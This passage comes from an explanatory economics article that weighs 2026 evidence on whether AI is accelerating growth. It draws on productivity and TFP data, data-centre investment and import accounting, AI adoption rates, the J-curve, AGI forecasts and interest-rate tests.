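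The latest figures barely change the date. Labour received 53.0% of American business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). At Nordhaus's pace, the share going to everything else, now 47%, would take another 70 years to reach 80%.

But extrapolating a straight line is an odd way to date an acceleration, since the theory predicts that the line will bend. The tests are also better at detecting a change that has begun than at ruling out one that depends on machines nobody has built yet. In the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter took the results as real evidence against an early singularity. Based only on economic arguments like these, he would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, but still give some probability to one arriving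 soon.

### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's signs and adds nine others. It drops the ratio of capital to output because that ratio might fall in an automated economy. This reasoning holds for the fully automated economy described earlier, which grew faster when each dollar of capital produced more output and the ratio was therefore lower.

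For each indicator, the lab estimates how much it normally fluctuates and where it would probably be now if its trend had stopped in 2010. A value above 80% of the simulated outcomes counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
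| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labour productivity; energy use; two measures of how much of an industry's costs go to capital |

Six of the twelve indicators have at least a mild rating, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both strong ratings are for trends that were already rising before 2010 and have simply continued, and several of the other rated indicators measure much the same thing, spending on computers and software. The three indicators that measure growth directly are all neutral, and the lab sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

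The two cost measures help assess whether a machine-run industry could separate from the human economy. They give the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counting the whole supply chain. Capital's share would be 100% in an industry that could copy itself without people. In electronics, the industry that makes AI's hardware, that share is flat or falling slightly, so the industry isn't becoming less dependent on paid labour.

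### Has American productivity sped up?

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.2% a year in American businesses outside farming between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. By the end of the later period, output per hour was about 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes this as a possible revival.

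AI is unlikely to explain most of the recent growth in US productivity, because that growth slowed as the use of AI spread. According to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish newspaper report on the revised American figures, productivity grew 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, it grew 2.1%. Growth in the third quarter alone was higher, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures vary too much for one quarter to show a trend.

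TFP growth, which leaves out gains from giving workers more equipment, is weaker still. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, an official data series, puts it at 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The average is 1.3% a year from 2021 but 0.7% from 2022, so whether growth looks strong or weak depends on the starting year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) attributes 1.7 points of the 2.6% rise in output in 2025 to additional labour and capital. The 0.8% TFP growth that year is almost exactly what Philippon's straight line predicts.

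World output shows no acceleration either, since the IMF expects it to grow more slowly in 2026 than in 2025.

### What data centres add to GDP

AI can raise GDP when companies spend money building data centres and when people use AI to produce more. The spending adds to growth immediately, but only while it keeps rising. If AI investment rose from 0.4% to 0.6% of world output in a year and displaced nothing else, it would add 0.2 percentage points to that year's growth. If spending then stayed at the new level, it would add nothing to growth the year after.

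Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The first estimate was 3.4%. In the figures published with that first estimate, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

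Much of that equipment came from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a company building a data centre spends $60 million on imported servers and $40 million on local builders, investment rises by $100 million. Statisticians subtract the $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs mostly local people and probably added to growth.

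Importing AI servers does not in itself lower American GDP, because the servers are counted as investment and then subtracted as imports. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, a Russian newspaper article, cites an estimate that AI imports cut American growth by about 1.5 percentage points in the third quarter, and wrongly concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. That quarter is also a poor guide to the trend, because companies had bought some equipment early to avoid a tariff due in December. The same article mentions that Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, had expected AI investment to add 0.4 points to American growth.

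A chip that America imports from Taiwan doesn't add to American GDP, but it does add to gross world product because it is part of Taiwan's output. So the AI boom adds more to world growth than the American figures suggest.

Spending on data centres may also crowd out other investment. American housebuilding fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Rainey says data centres displaced it, while Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates. Both may be right, since heavy borrowing for data centres can raise interest rates for other borrowers.

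### From faster tasks to a bigger economy

AI's effect depends on how much work it is used for and how much it improves that work. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, gives estimates for the United States. About 36% of people used generative AI at the end of 2025, up from 30% a year earlier, but only about 13% of working-age adults use it every day. It was involved in 4.1% of working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025, mostly for individual tasks such as drafting text or looking things up.

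The share of work hours in which people use AI limits the total gain. In the table below, the second column applies the gain from AI to 5.7% of work hours. The other two show the result if AI spreads to all work over 10 or 40 years.

| Gain in output per hour where people use AI | Rise in total output at 5.7% of hours | Extra annual growth if AI reaches all work in 10 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
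| 25% | 1.4% | 2.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Doubled | 5.7% | 7.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Tenfold | 51% | 26 points | 5.9 points |

These figures are on the high side because they ignore bottleneck tasks and assume people want the extra output. Even so, a 25% gain spread over 40 years would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth. Explosive growth requires a huge gain that spreads quickly.

Gains from AI also shrink between a single task and the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study of software that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. The smaller rise in releases could happen if writing code takes 36% of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while design, testing and review take as long as before. The lack of a matching rise in downloads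 is a bigger problem for growth, because a program that nobody uses adds very little to what the economy produces. These results are also a reason for caution about the much larger gains that AI laboratories report for their own engineers.

Few firms have reorganised their work around AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take more than eleven years to reach 90%, though new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A firm can also count as a user long before AI does much of its work.

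### Why the gains may take time

Electricity is the usual comparison. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't see their big productivity gains until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to factory design. A steam engine drove every machine through one system of shafts and belts, so early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the rest. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. Computers followed a similar path. They spread through offices in the 1970s and 1980s, but American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

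Reorganising work around AI can lower measured productivity at first. If a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off production to redesign how it works, its output falls by about 10%, and the statistics largely omit the value of the new design. Once the redesign succeeds, productivity rises above its old level. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks the US has entered the rising part of the curve. In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the economy was moving from experiments with AI to "structural utility". He had found a small group of firms and workers who use AI agents to automate whole chains of work, finishing in hours what used to take weeks. Five months later, his lab's tracker still showed no break in productivity growth.

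The J-curve may well hide some of AI's benefits, but it can't hide an explosion in growth. If 2% of all working hours went into redesigning work, measured productivity would be about 2% too low, which is a one-time error in its level. To hide an extra two percentage points of growth every year, the share of hours spent on redesign would have to rise by another two percentage points every year.

Laws can also delay AI's effect on growth. New drugs still need testing and approval, however quickly AI designs them. Many countries also require a licensed person to prescribe medicine, certify a building or fly passengers, even if a machine could do the work. People whose jobs are at risk have good reason to defend such rules, and residents may object to a new data centre or power line nearby. Hospitals, schools and government offices make up a large part of a rich economy, and many would lose little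 by adopting AI late.

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Firms can get a new model over the internet without rebuilding anything, and a sufficiently capable AI could do part of the reorganising itself. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. If such firms began with 1% of an industry's sales and their sales grew 50% a year while their rivals' stayed flat, they would have half the market in a little over eleven years, or in under seven if their sales doubled every year.

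That is far quicker than 40 years, but it applies best to industries that are easy to enter. Software, marketing and customer support could change this quickly, but a new hospital needs permits, a building and doctors, and patients can't easily judge whether it is better. Since spending shifts towards industries that improve slowly, late adopters would have more effect on total growth as other industries sped ahead.

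### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on growth cover the next few years and assume AI not much better than today's. The OECD's estimate of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year covers productivity, while Oxford Economics' estimate of 0.4 points covers spending on equipment, so their similar size is a coincidence. Acemoglu's estimate is lower than both.

Surveys of AI progress cover a longer period but usually concern something other than GDP. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median answer was 80%. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) expected it in 2047.

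In that survey, AGI meant AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a demanding standard, but it excludes most construction, repair and care work. That work could still limit economic growth, so a forecaster could expect AGI in 2047 but still expect ordinary growth in 2048.

The experts and the superforecasters gave almost the same date for AGI, so their disagreement about growth is probably more about what happens after it arrives. The 2018 survey of growth economists couldn't separate the timing of advanced AI from its effect on growth. Asking people what growth rate they expect ten years after a clearly defined kind of AI arrives would separate the two.

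### What interest rates should show

Investors who expected explosive growth would have less reason to save, because they would expect to be much richer later. To persuade them to lend, borrowers would have to pay more. Economists often write this as

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. ρ measures people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Very profitable machines would also raise rates, since firms would borrow heavily to buy them. Fear of an AI catastrophe would have the same effect, because people who might not live to spend their savings have less reason to save.

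Real interest rates have risen, but not dramatically. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab measures them using the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds, which it describes as "elevated but not decisively outside" its historical range. The lab's tracker rated this indicator neutral in an earlier edition and mild by July 2026.

This rules out a widespread, confident expectation of explosive growth within ten years, but investors could still be quite uncertain about whether it will happen. Suppose they think consumption might grow 1.5% a year for the whole decade, or 1.5% a year for five years and then 30% a year for five. With θ at 1, the possibility of explosive growth raises the ten-year rate as follows.

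| Probability of explosive growth | Rise in the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 points |
| 25% | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 4.4 points |
| 100% | 12.4 points |

A 10% chance has a small effect because investors price a bond mainly for the case where growth stays slow and money stays scarce, which is when the bond is worth most to its owner. A rise of 0.7 points is also hard to interpret, because government borrowing, the cost of a war or the data-centre boom itself could each cause one.

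Critics of the test also doubt that bond prices reflect future growth. Most investors may not have thought about explosive growth, and the few who expect it don't have enough money to move the market. They also have little reason to bet on it by borrowing at today's rates, since the bet pays off when they expect to be rich anyway. Investors might also expect explosive growth but think most of the gains will go to other people. A worker who expects AI to take her job has a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down.

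A ten-year bond issued at the end of 2026 matures in 2036, so its yield would hardly respond if investors expected growth to take off in 2047.
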